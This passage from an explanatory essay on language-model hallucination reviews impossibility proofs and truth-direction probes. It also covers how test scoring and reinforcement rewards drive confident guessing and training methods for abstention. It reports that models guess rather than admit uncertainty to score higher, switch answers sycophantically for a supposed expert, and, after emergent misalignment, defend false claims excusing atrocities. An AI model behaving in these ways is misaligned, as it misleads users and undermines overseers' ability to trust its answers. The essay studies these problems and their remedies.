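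*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, including Adam Kalai, 2018) had already shown that a limited model can produce mostly invalid output even when it fits the data as well as possible. The paper considers a generative model that can only spread its probability evenly over a rectangle. Suppose the possible outputs form a grid of ten by ten squares, and only the ten squares on one diagonal are valid. A rectangle that misses any of the ten gives a valid output no probability, which makes its loss infinite. The rectangle with the lowest loss is therefore the whole grid, and 90% of its output is invalid. A rectangle that contains only valid squares can cover just one of them.

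More valid examples can't fix this, because they don't show where the invalid squares are. Hanneke and colleagues describe a model trained on poems by four-year-olds and papers from a leading mathematics journal. It might learn to write papers in the right style but with invalid proofs, and without examples of invalid proofs, its training would not discourage them. The researchers therefore let the learner check whether a particular output is invalid, as a compiler checks whether a formula is properly written. Even then, a learner that must choose from a fixed family of models can need a number of checks that grows exponentially with the complexity of the problem, far more than a learner that may output any distribution.

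### True examples that fit two different worlds

True examples can also leave it unclear which new statements are true. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) prove in *No Free Lunch* that this can happen even when a learner only has to choose between two models, one of which never outputs a falsehood.

The proof treats statements as points on a line from 0 to 1. Model L outputs random points from the left half, and model R from the right half. In one possible world, every point in the left half is true, but only a huge, finite scatter of points in the right half is. Half of the training examples come from the left half, and half from the scatter. In the other world, the two halves swap roles. Either way, the training examples are spread over the whole line, almost certainly without repeats, so the learner can't tell which world it is in. If it chooses model R in the first world, the model's outputs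 miss the scattered true points with probability 1, so they are all false. For any method of choosing and any number of examples, there is a world in which the learner picks the model with only false outputs more than a third of the time.

The example is artificial, and it depends on limiting the learner to two models. Without that limit, the learner could repeat its training examples and never be wrong, but it would never produce anything new. Wu and colleagues also prove a positive result for a learner that knows in advance that the set of true statements belongs to a sufficiently simple family. A family is simple enough if its VC dimension, the largest number of statements it can divide into true and false in every possible way, is finite. A learner that may output any distribution can then keep its error rate as low as we like while producing output as varied as its source. The procedure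 is far too slow to run in practice, but it matters because the knowledge about the facts comes from outside the training examples. Wu and colleagues compare this knowledge to the human feedback that developers use in post-training.

Avoiding errors can also make a model's output less varied. Suppose a learner has seen the numbers 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the valid numbers might be either all even numbers or only powers of two. It can safely continue with 32 and 64, but it may then leave out valid numbers such as 6, while if it outputs 6, it may be wrong. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan in 2024, and Alkis Kalavasis and two co-authors in 2025, studied this trade-off mathematically. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the results, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range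 of valid output.

### Questions designed to defeat every model

Ziwei Xu and two co-authors made a more sweeping claim in 2024, that no computable language model can avoid hallucination. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) restate the argument in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. It uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all possible models and all possible questions, then define the truth so that it differs from model 1's answer to question 1, from model 2's answer to question 2, and so on:

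| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model can be made wrong infinitely often, but their proof contains a mistake. It pairs question k with model k mod (k + 1), which is always model k, so it tests each model only once. The proof would work if the list repeated every model infinitely often.

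They also use the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Suppose a language model answered yes or no for every program and was wrong about only finitely many. We could put the correct answers for those programs in a table, use the model for all the others, and solve the halting problem. Any model that answers for every program must therefore be wrong about infinitely many.

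We learn little about ordinary questions from these proofs, because the truth in the table depends on the models' answers, unlike the date of Kalai's birthday. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that real prompts and answers have a limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and a system with enough data and resources could in principle store them all. He also reports a reply by Suzuki and colleagues, who proved that good enough data and algorithms can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as we like. Their result is compatible with the earlier proofs, because a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions that hardly anyone asks.

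### What "I don't know" changes

A system can avoid most of these results by declining to answer. No program can solve the halting problem, but a program can reply "I don't know" when asked whether a particular program will stop. Bowen Xu criticises Ziwei Xu and colleagues for counting such a reply as an error. Kalai and colleagues likewise hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It never hallucinates, because it answers only questions that these cover, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

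Their theorem allows this because such a system gives "I don't know" far more probability than it has in ordinary text, which makes δ large. Training with cross-entropy alone would remove this difference, but post-training can introduce it by rewarding other things. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect false statements from a base model, but it doesn't rule out a chatbot that makes none.

A truthful system can be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense and still state its confidence accurately. The theorem concerns how often the model generates each reply, whereas users usually care whether answers that come with "I'm 90% sure" are right nine times out of ten. A system could answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, report that confidence accurately, and still have a large δ. Accurate confidence doesn't guarantee truthfulness either. Kalai and colleagues note that a model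 would be perfectly calibrated if all its answers were false and it reported 0% confidence in each.

Refusing to answer has a drawback too. Bowen Xu gives the example of a machine that has been told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x. We would expect it to work out 1 × 2 without being told the answer. A system that generalised this way in an unfamiliar world would sometimes be wrong, as people are, because the future may not resemble the past. In this sense, Xu considers hallucination inevitable for any general intelligence. His argument is the problem of induction, which David Hume made famous. It gives no error rate, but it implies that a system can't generalise without limit and still be free of error. Adding a second model to check the first doesn't avoid the problem, since the second must also generalise to cases it hasn't seen.

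### Testing the theory on real errors

The prediction about facts that appear once is easier to test than the impossibility proofs, because researchers can count how often facts appear in a training collection they control. Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns released an empirical study of hallucination, singleton rates and miscalibration in 2025. Kalai and colleagues, who derived the predicted relationship, say the study "largely corroborates" it. This is encouraging, although they are assessing a test of their own theory. The study also leaves open what share of a commercial chatbot's errors the relationship explains, since post-training changes the calibration on which the bound depends.

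Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for errors that models make despite having the necessary information. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models had to answer 2,925 questions with only a name, without web search or other tools. They chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. Models made many of these errors even though they correctly answered separate questions about the facts involved.

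A second set of 500 questions covered everyday choices. In the motivating example, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The Gemini model made 18 mistakes (3.6%), GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182 (36.4%). Hu and colleagues designed the questions to be misleading, so these percentages don't indicate how often models give wrong answers in normal use.

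Hu and colleagues explain the errors by the frequency of associations in the training text. Suppose the text links short distances with walking 50 times as often as it links car washes with driving. If the prompt does not favour either association, and each leads to its own answer with equal confidence, the model should recommend walking with odds of 50 to 1. This prediction depends heavily on the assumption about the prompt. The prompt contains the decisive clue, yet the theory assumes that the clue has no effect on which association the model follows. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when the training text often mentions both cues together, because the model may then have learned which one matters.

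The experiments are more informative than this theory because they show that a model can answer wrongly even when it can state the relevant facts. Facts missing from the training text therefore explain only some of the errors. Adding facts would help with an unknown birthday, but not necessarily with the car wash example, where the user has already supplied all the necessary information.

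## The case that prediction makes models track the truth

Many of the models that Hu and colleagues tested chose the wrong scientist although they could state the relevant facts when asked separately. This is unsurprising on a rival view of prediction, which holds that predicting text well pushes a model to keep track of what is true, whether or not its answers show it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, accept that a language model only estimates which words are likely to follow which, but they reject Shanahan's conclusion that its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. An investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about companies, because accurate beliefs help her make money. Tracking facts could help a model predict text in the same way.

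### Truth as a means to prediction

A single fact, such as the location of Paris, affects many kinds of text, including train timetables, novels, weather reports and lists of embassies. A model with limited parameters can predict all of these better by storing the location once than by storing separate word patterns for each kind of text. A model also predicts stories better if it keeps facts separate from characters' beliefs. Suppose a family in a novel expects to drive across a bridge, but an earlier chapter mentions that a flood has washed it away. A model that relied on the family's beliefs would predict the next page badly.

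Knowing how reliable an author is also helps a model predict what she will write next. Suppose 10% of authors are careful and get 95% of their statements right, while the rest get only 30% right. If nothing else is known about an author, her next statement has a 36.5% chance of being true. If her first three statements are true, the probability that she is careful rises from 10% to about 78%, and the probability that her next statement is true rises to 81%. So signs that an author is careful can make a true continuation more likely than a false one. To use these signs, a model needs some internal way of distinguishing true statements from false ones, whatever their subject. But after three false statements, the same ability would lead it to predict that the next one has only a 30% chance of being true. Learning to predict text can therefore lead a model to represent what is true without training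 it to state what is true.

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) collects early evidence that models represent the outside world. Models that had seen only lists of moves in a board game formed internal representations of the board. Others inferred what the author of a document knew and used this to predict the rest, and some could distinguish common misconceptions from facts. Bowman called these abilities weak and sporadic, but expected them to become more robust in larger models. GPT-4's base model was also well calibrated, which fits this view.

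Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that language models must have beliefs. Evolutionary theorists have described situations in which a creature does better by misjudging the stakes of a contest, or by not forming beliefs at all. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it is largely an empirical question whether predicting text is more like one of these situations or more like investing.

### Training a probe on labelled statements

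As a transformer processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Researchers look for a record of truth in these numbers with a probe, a small separate classifier. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect true and false statements about familiar subjects and label them.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations h at its last token in one layer. Earlier tokens can't reflect the whole sentence, because information in these models flows only forward.
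3. Leave the model unchanged and fit the probe's weights w and constant b so that the formula below gives values near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones.
4. Test the probe on a subject that was not in its training set.

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights define what researchers call a truth direction in the space of possible activations.

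Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported good results in 2023 using small neural networks as probes instead of this single formula. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30B. Their probes of the last layer correctly classified 72% of the statements about animals and 97% of those about capitals, though the training set included many similar statements about cities.

Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained only on positive sentences classified between 37% and 41% of the negated scientific facts correctly, which is worse than guessing. When the positive versions of these facts and 550 negated statements about companies were added to the training set, accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently found a feature that accompanies truth in positive sentences but not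 in negated ones.

More varied training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the labels would remain a problem. A probe learns to predict labels, and people can reliably label only statements they already know to be true or false. A probe that detected what textbooks say, or what most people believe, could therefore score as well as one that detected truth.

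### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), answers each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training then minimises the average, over all n questions, of

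$$L_{\mathrm{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\,p_i^-\}^2\Big)$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalises uncertainty, because otherwise a probe could output 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero.

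A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would also have a loss of zero. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No". The loss also doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". They evaluated the probe using whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so a useless probe would still score at least 50%.

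Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to imitate the mistakes in its output while still representing the right answers internally. However, the wrong answers didn't mislead most of the other models, so those models provided little evidence either way.

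When Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to simple sentences and their negations in LLaMA 30B, the loss was close to zero but the accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave positive sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true. The probe had learned to detect negation despite the subtraction. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent one isn't necessarily knowledge.

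Levinstein and Herrmann's more general objection is that many properties besides truth are logically coherent, and a better subtraction wouldn't answer it. A probe for what most people believe would give "cats are mammals" a high value and its negation a low one, so its loss would be low.

### Where newer probes succeed and fail

Newer studies usually report AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

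In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes in layers 4 to 10 classified such sentences almost perfectly but got almost every negated one wrong. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked on both. The choice of layer may explain some earlier probe failures, but it doesn't obviously explain those that Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they used late layers.

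The probes did worse when checking a statement took several steps. One task gave a list of five cities and stated how many were in a certain country. Probes trained on this task scored 0.82 on it, but probes trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the probes may do better on larger ones.

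In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied how a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, represents statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others. But the fictional truths included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is correct only within a novel, so the probes may detect what is right in a given setting rather than what is true of the world.

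The same probes failed on sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, asked them again on behalf of a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer, and collected the cases in which the model switched to that answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 at detecting these switches. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a shared signal exists, but finding it required examples of sycophancy. Post-training seems to make the signal harder to find. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70B model but 0.62 in the chat version.

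### What a model says in character

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin. For each figure, the researchers wrote falsehoods that people of the time believed, such as the claim that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous ether, and falsehoods on the same topics that those people would have rejected. They set a scale on which ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1.

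After training on 300 in-character answers per figure, Llama 3.3 70B played its roles convincingly, but its scores for the falsehoods of the period rose by only 0.05. When a challenger asked whether it was sure, it defended the falsehoods just 14% of the time. After a longer procedure, which trained the model on a description of the character and on its reflections about itself, the scores rose by 0.12 and the model defended the falsehoods 62% of the time.

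The largest change came from training the model on harmful medical advice. This caused emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Scores for false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims in a wider set. Developers therefore can't assume that further training will leave a previously found truth signal unchanged.

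Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand for these probe scores and behaviours. They warn that the probes might track how plausible or likely a statement is. The lighter training raised the average score for the period's falsehoods by only 0.05, to 0.43. Old scientific errors tend to sound more plausible than "Paris is in Japan", which could explain the high starting score.

### Components that favour answering or abstaining

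A model's activations can also contain signs that a question cannot be answered. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why models sometimes answer such questions anyway. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The unanswerable questions included some that nobody can answer and others given without a document needed to answer them.

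Before a model produces its first token, it gives every possible token a score z, which it then converts into a probability. Nguyen and colleagues defined the margin

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

where the first score belongs to the leading token that would begin an answer, and the second to the leading token that would begin a reply such as "I don't know". In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, which made the leading answer token about 26 times as likely as the leading abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

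The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, with model averages ranging from 11% to 41%. The output scores contained some information about unanswerability, but it hadn't lowered the margin enough to prevent this.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to each attention head, which moves information between tokens, and to each block that processes tokens separately. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed every gate towards open, and in another towards closed. Gates that stayed closed despite the push to open marked components that favour abstaining, and gates that stayed open despite the push to close marked components that favour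 answering. Across models, the two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of components. Those that favour answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining came later and often failed to reverse the decision.

Removing the components that favour answering lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for the same number of random components. Nguyen and colleagues also strengthened each group by up to three times:

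| Change to the model | Abstains on answerable questions | Answers unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Strengthen components that favour answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Strengthen components that favour abstaining | 41.5% | 19.7% |

This shows that the components influence the decision, but each change reduced one kind of error and increased the other, much as moving a threshold would. Feeding the components' separate contributions to a small classifier worked better. The classifier made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin alone, and wrongly abstained on only 12.7% of answerable questions. But an existing detector that reads the model's full activations averaged 79% on the same tests, so knowing the circuit added only about two points.

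### Reading and steering the signal

If a model represents the truth but says something else, developers could run a probe alongside it and withhold replies that the probe marks as false. They could also steer the model by adding a truth direction to its activations while it writes. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which this kind of steering made models more truthful.

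Steering also tests whether a model uses the signal a probe detects. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can forecast prices accurately by reversing the tips, but the forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle doesn't act on them. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they hold that an internal pattern represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the pattern can be wrong. A probe's accuracy establishes only that the pattern carries the information.

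Ying and colleagues found weak evidence that models use truth directions when they answer questions. They steered Llama 3.1 8B along such directions on 1,024 factual questions and measured how strongly it preferred the correct answer to a wrong one of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, whereas the direction common to all kinds lowered them by about 7%. Steering had almost no effect where the model initially preferred the wrong answer, which is where users most need it. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction may be more useful for monitoring a model than for steering it.

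Monitoring has gaps too. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, no probe can recover it from the activations, though one might detect that the model is guessing. Nguyen and colleagues didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions, so their classifier may not catch a wrong birthday. Probes can also miss kinds of falsehood that weren't in their training set, as happened with sycophancy. A developer who withheld every reply that a probe marked as false would be enforcing the probe's classification, which is only as reliable as the feature the probe has found.

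### Truth or common assertion?

Most of the statements in these experiments can't show whether a probe detects truth or what people usually assert, since a statement like "Paris is in France" is both true and widely asserted. Sturgeon's historical falsehoods separate truth from a character's opinions, but not from the modern consensus. Bowman's observation that models can identify misconceptions doesn't settle the matter either, because many books and websites correct them. Sturgeon and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in models by further training. The models treated many of these facts much like genuine knowledge, but the implanted beliefs were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge about the world. Internal signals can therefore change to match new text even when it is false, though what else the model has learned may limit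 this change.

Levinstein and Herrmann suggest testing probes on invented games of chance. A prompt might describe a draw from an urn of six yellow balls and four purple ones, then state that the ball drawn is purple. A good probe of the model's degree of belief should give this statement a probability of 0.4. Because the urn is invented, the probe couldn't get that number from how often people have asserted the statement about it. CCS is unsuited to this test because its loss pushes every probability towards 0 or 1.

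A more decisive experiment would use training text in which truth and common assertion disagree. Suppose 80 of 100 documents give the wrong depth for an invented lake and none gives the right one, but a reader could calculate the right depth from a separate set of survey notes. Researchers could train a probe on unrelated subjects and apply it to both depths. If the probe favoured the calculated depth, and if removing its direction made the model worse at predicting related documents, that would be good evidence that the model represents and uses the truth. If the probe favoured the repeated depth, it would probably be detecting what people usually assert. Even in the first case, the base model would tend to give the wrong depth whenever a prompt resembled the 80 documents, because that is the better prediction.

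## The case that scoring and rewards cause the guessing

A base model will make up a birthday it has never seen. Post-training could teach it to reply "I don't know" instead, yet chatbots went on guessing. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three of them what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none admitted to being unsure. In the second half of their argument, Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test their models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model can expect a higher score if it guesses when unsure.

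### One decision under different scoring rules

Students who lose nothing for a wrong answer should fill in every blank, and Kalai and colleagues describe language models as always in "test-taking" mode. Under right-or-wrong scoring, "I don't know" earns 0. At least one of the finitely many answers a model could give must have some chance of being right, so its expected score is above 0. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

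A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's best answer is right with probability q, the expected score for giving it is

$$E(\text{answer}) = q - L(1-q)$$

This is above zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, the decision depends on the penalty:

| Points lost per error | Expected score for answering | Confidence needed to answer | Best choice |
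|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | any | answer |
| 1 | 0.2 | above 50% | answer |
| 3 | −0.6 | above 75% | abstain |
| 9 | −3.0 | above 90% | abstain |

A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving partial credit for abstaining. A credit of 0.75 points leads to the same decisions as a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer. A model that is 60% confident would score 0.6 on average by answering, less than the 0.75 for "I don't know".

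Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, including multiple-choice exams, programming tasks and competition mathematics. Nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But WildBench may also favor guessing, because its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors.

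The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini later, so a developer can evidently accept a lower accuracy score for fewer errors.

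### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues would keep the existing tests but state the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. They might tell the model that a wrong answer loses one point, so it should abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right. If there were no penalty, they would ask for its best guess.

They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models from the second half of 2025. They also tried a simple way of reducing errors, in which each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The model gave its first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise.

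| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated | Same, with agreement check | Score, one-point penalty stated | Same, with agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without a stated rubric, the check cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9%, but it also discarded some right answers. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject the check. With a stated penalty of 1, 3 or 9 points, the check raised every model's score. When the stated penalty was zero, the prompt told the models never to abstain, so they instead picked the better of their two answers, which raised scores slightly.

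An unannounced one-point penalty would also have favoured the check, but announcing the penalty lets a model adjust. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 under a one-point penalty when the prompt didn't mention it and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

These adjustments were too small at the higher stated penalties of 3 and 9 points. Without the check, all four models had negative scores, so they would have done better by declining every question.

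The experiment shows which methods a test would encourage developers to adopt. It doesn't establish that the old scores caused the guessing, because nobody retrained a model under the new ones. Evidence for that has to come from studies that change the reward.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards make models overconfident

Pretraining and right-or-wrong rewards push a model's probabilities in different directions. Suppose that, on the information the model has, one answer to a question is right with probability 60% and another with probability 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest if the model gives them 60% and 40% of the time. But if a right answer earns a reward of 1 and the model gives the first answer with probability x, the expected reward is

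$$0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x$$

This is highest at x = 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving the first answer every time, and the probability it assigns to that answer no longer reflects that the answer is wrong in four cases out of ten. This may be why GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities, so x may stay below 1.

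A right-or-wrong reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states in words, so it doesn't keep that stated confidence accurate. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions, and models must also give a confidence level. Kalai and colleagues found that every reported accuracy on it was below 30% and most models had calibration errors above 70%.

Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), a method by Mehul Damani and colleagues, makes the stated confidence part of the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 2c − c², and a wrong one loses c². If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is

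$$q(2c - c^2) - (1-q)c^2 = 2qc - c^2$$

which is highest when c equals q. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, claiming certainty earns 0.20 on average, claiming 30% earns 0.27, and claiming 60% earns 0.36. An honest confidence earns q² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Software can then hide any answer whose stated confidence is too low.

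### Training a model to abstain

Other methods reward abstention directly. TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. But a user who wants a film recommendation and a nurse checking a dose need different thresholds, and TruthRL has only one.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold in the prompt. A user might set a target of 90%, meaning that at least nine in ten of the answers given should be right. During training, the penalty for an error is p/(1 − p), where p is the target, so an error loses 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used the same rewards, but its models made errors about equally often whatever the target. Its developers blamed the noise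 from training on many targets at once, while another group argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every penalty.

He and colleagues traced the failure to one step in the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight replies are right and earn 1 point each, and two are wrong. With a penalty of 1 point, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so a wrong reply gets (−1 − 0.5)/0.87 = −1.73. With a penalty of 9 points, the average is −1.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, so a wrong reply gets (−9 + 1.5)/4.33, which is also −1.73. The division removes the size of the penalty from the training signal whenever a group contains only two kinds of outcome, and groups with all three kinds were rare.

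Without the division, a wrong reply gets −1.5 in the first case and −7.5 in the second. But questions with high targets can then dominate training and make it unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards for a target by (1 − p)<sup>b</sup>, which shrinks them most at high targets without changing when answering is worthwhile. They raise b from 0 to 1 during training, so the differences between targets are largest at the start.

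They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematical and factual questions. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine percentage points below the highest target. With the earlier method and with TruthRL, abstention hardly changed.

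The larger model did better. The table shows its accuracy when it had to answer every question, and how far its accuracy on answered questions fell short of the target, averaged over ten targets from 0% to 90%. SimpleQA Verified is a revised version of the SimpleQA test.

| Training of the 30B model | Accuracy if forced to answer | Average shortfall, all tests pooled | Average shortfall, SimpleQA Verified |
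|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 64.0% | 4.5 points | 37.2 points |
| RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 points | 36.7 points |
| Explicit targets | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 36.8 points |

So teaching the model to abstain did not reduce its accuracy, and the pooled results almost met the targets. But on obscure facts, shown in the last column, none of the three methods did much better than a model that was always wrong, which would have a shortfall of 45 points. The model trained with explicit targets abstained more often there, which reduced its losses, but the answers it still gave were nearly as unreliable as before.

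A smaller study had less success with rewards. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B on 504 trivia questions with four versions of a reward that penalised errors. None of the changes they compared gave a consistent improvement over three training runs each. When the threshold stated in the prompt rose from 65% to 85%, the version meant to follow it answered only 2 percentage points fewer questions. The drop was just as large in a version with a fixed penalty, so the wording of the prompt may explain it.

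Terven and colleagues gave a reward of 1 − p for a right answer, −p for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If every sampled reply is an answer, a higher p lowers all the rewards equally, and subtracting the average reward cancels the change. He and colleagues' method reaches this reward only at the end of training. When they used it from the start, their model also failed to distinguish between targets. The two studies therefore agree more than their main findings suggest, although Terven and colleagues also used far less training data.

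### Can a language model choose not to answer?

Some critics think that rewards can't solve the problem. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that it makes no sense to blame a transformer for guessing, because it always computes a next token and has no mechanism for withholding one. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, so a low probability means that the model has seen few similar passages, not that it recognises its own ignorance. On this view, "I don't know" is just another pattern, which the model produces in contexts like those where it learned the phrase. Without such cues, it will make something up, whatever the reward.

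The first step doesn't rule out abstention, because "I don't know" is itself a series of tokens that training can make more or less likely, like any other reply. Kalai and colleagues' argument requires only that replies with higher rewards become more frequent, not that the model deliberates.

Kalai and colleagues' figures allow a rough test, which suggests that when GPT-5-mini abstained, it mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong. With no rubric, it answered 36.8% of the SimpleQA questions and got 43% of those right. When the prompt told it to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, nearly all that remained. This raised the share of questions it got right only from 16.0% to 21.8%, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. The gap between 43% and 9% is evidence against the claim that the model can't tell when to abstain, because its abstentions would then have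 little to do with whether its answers would have been wrong.

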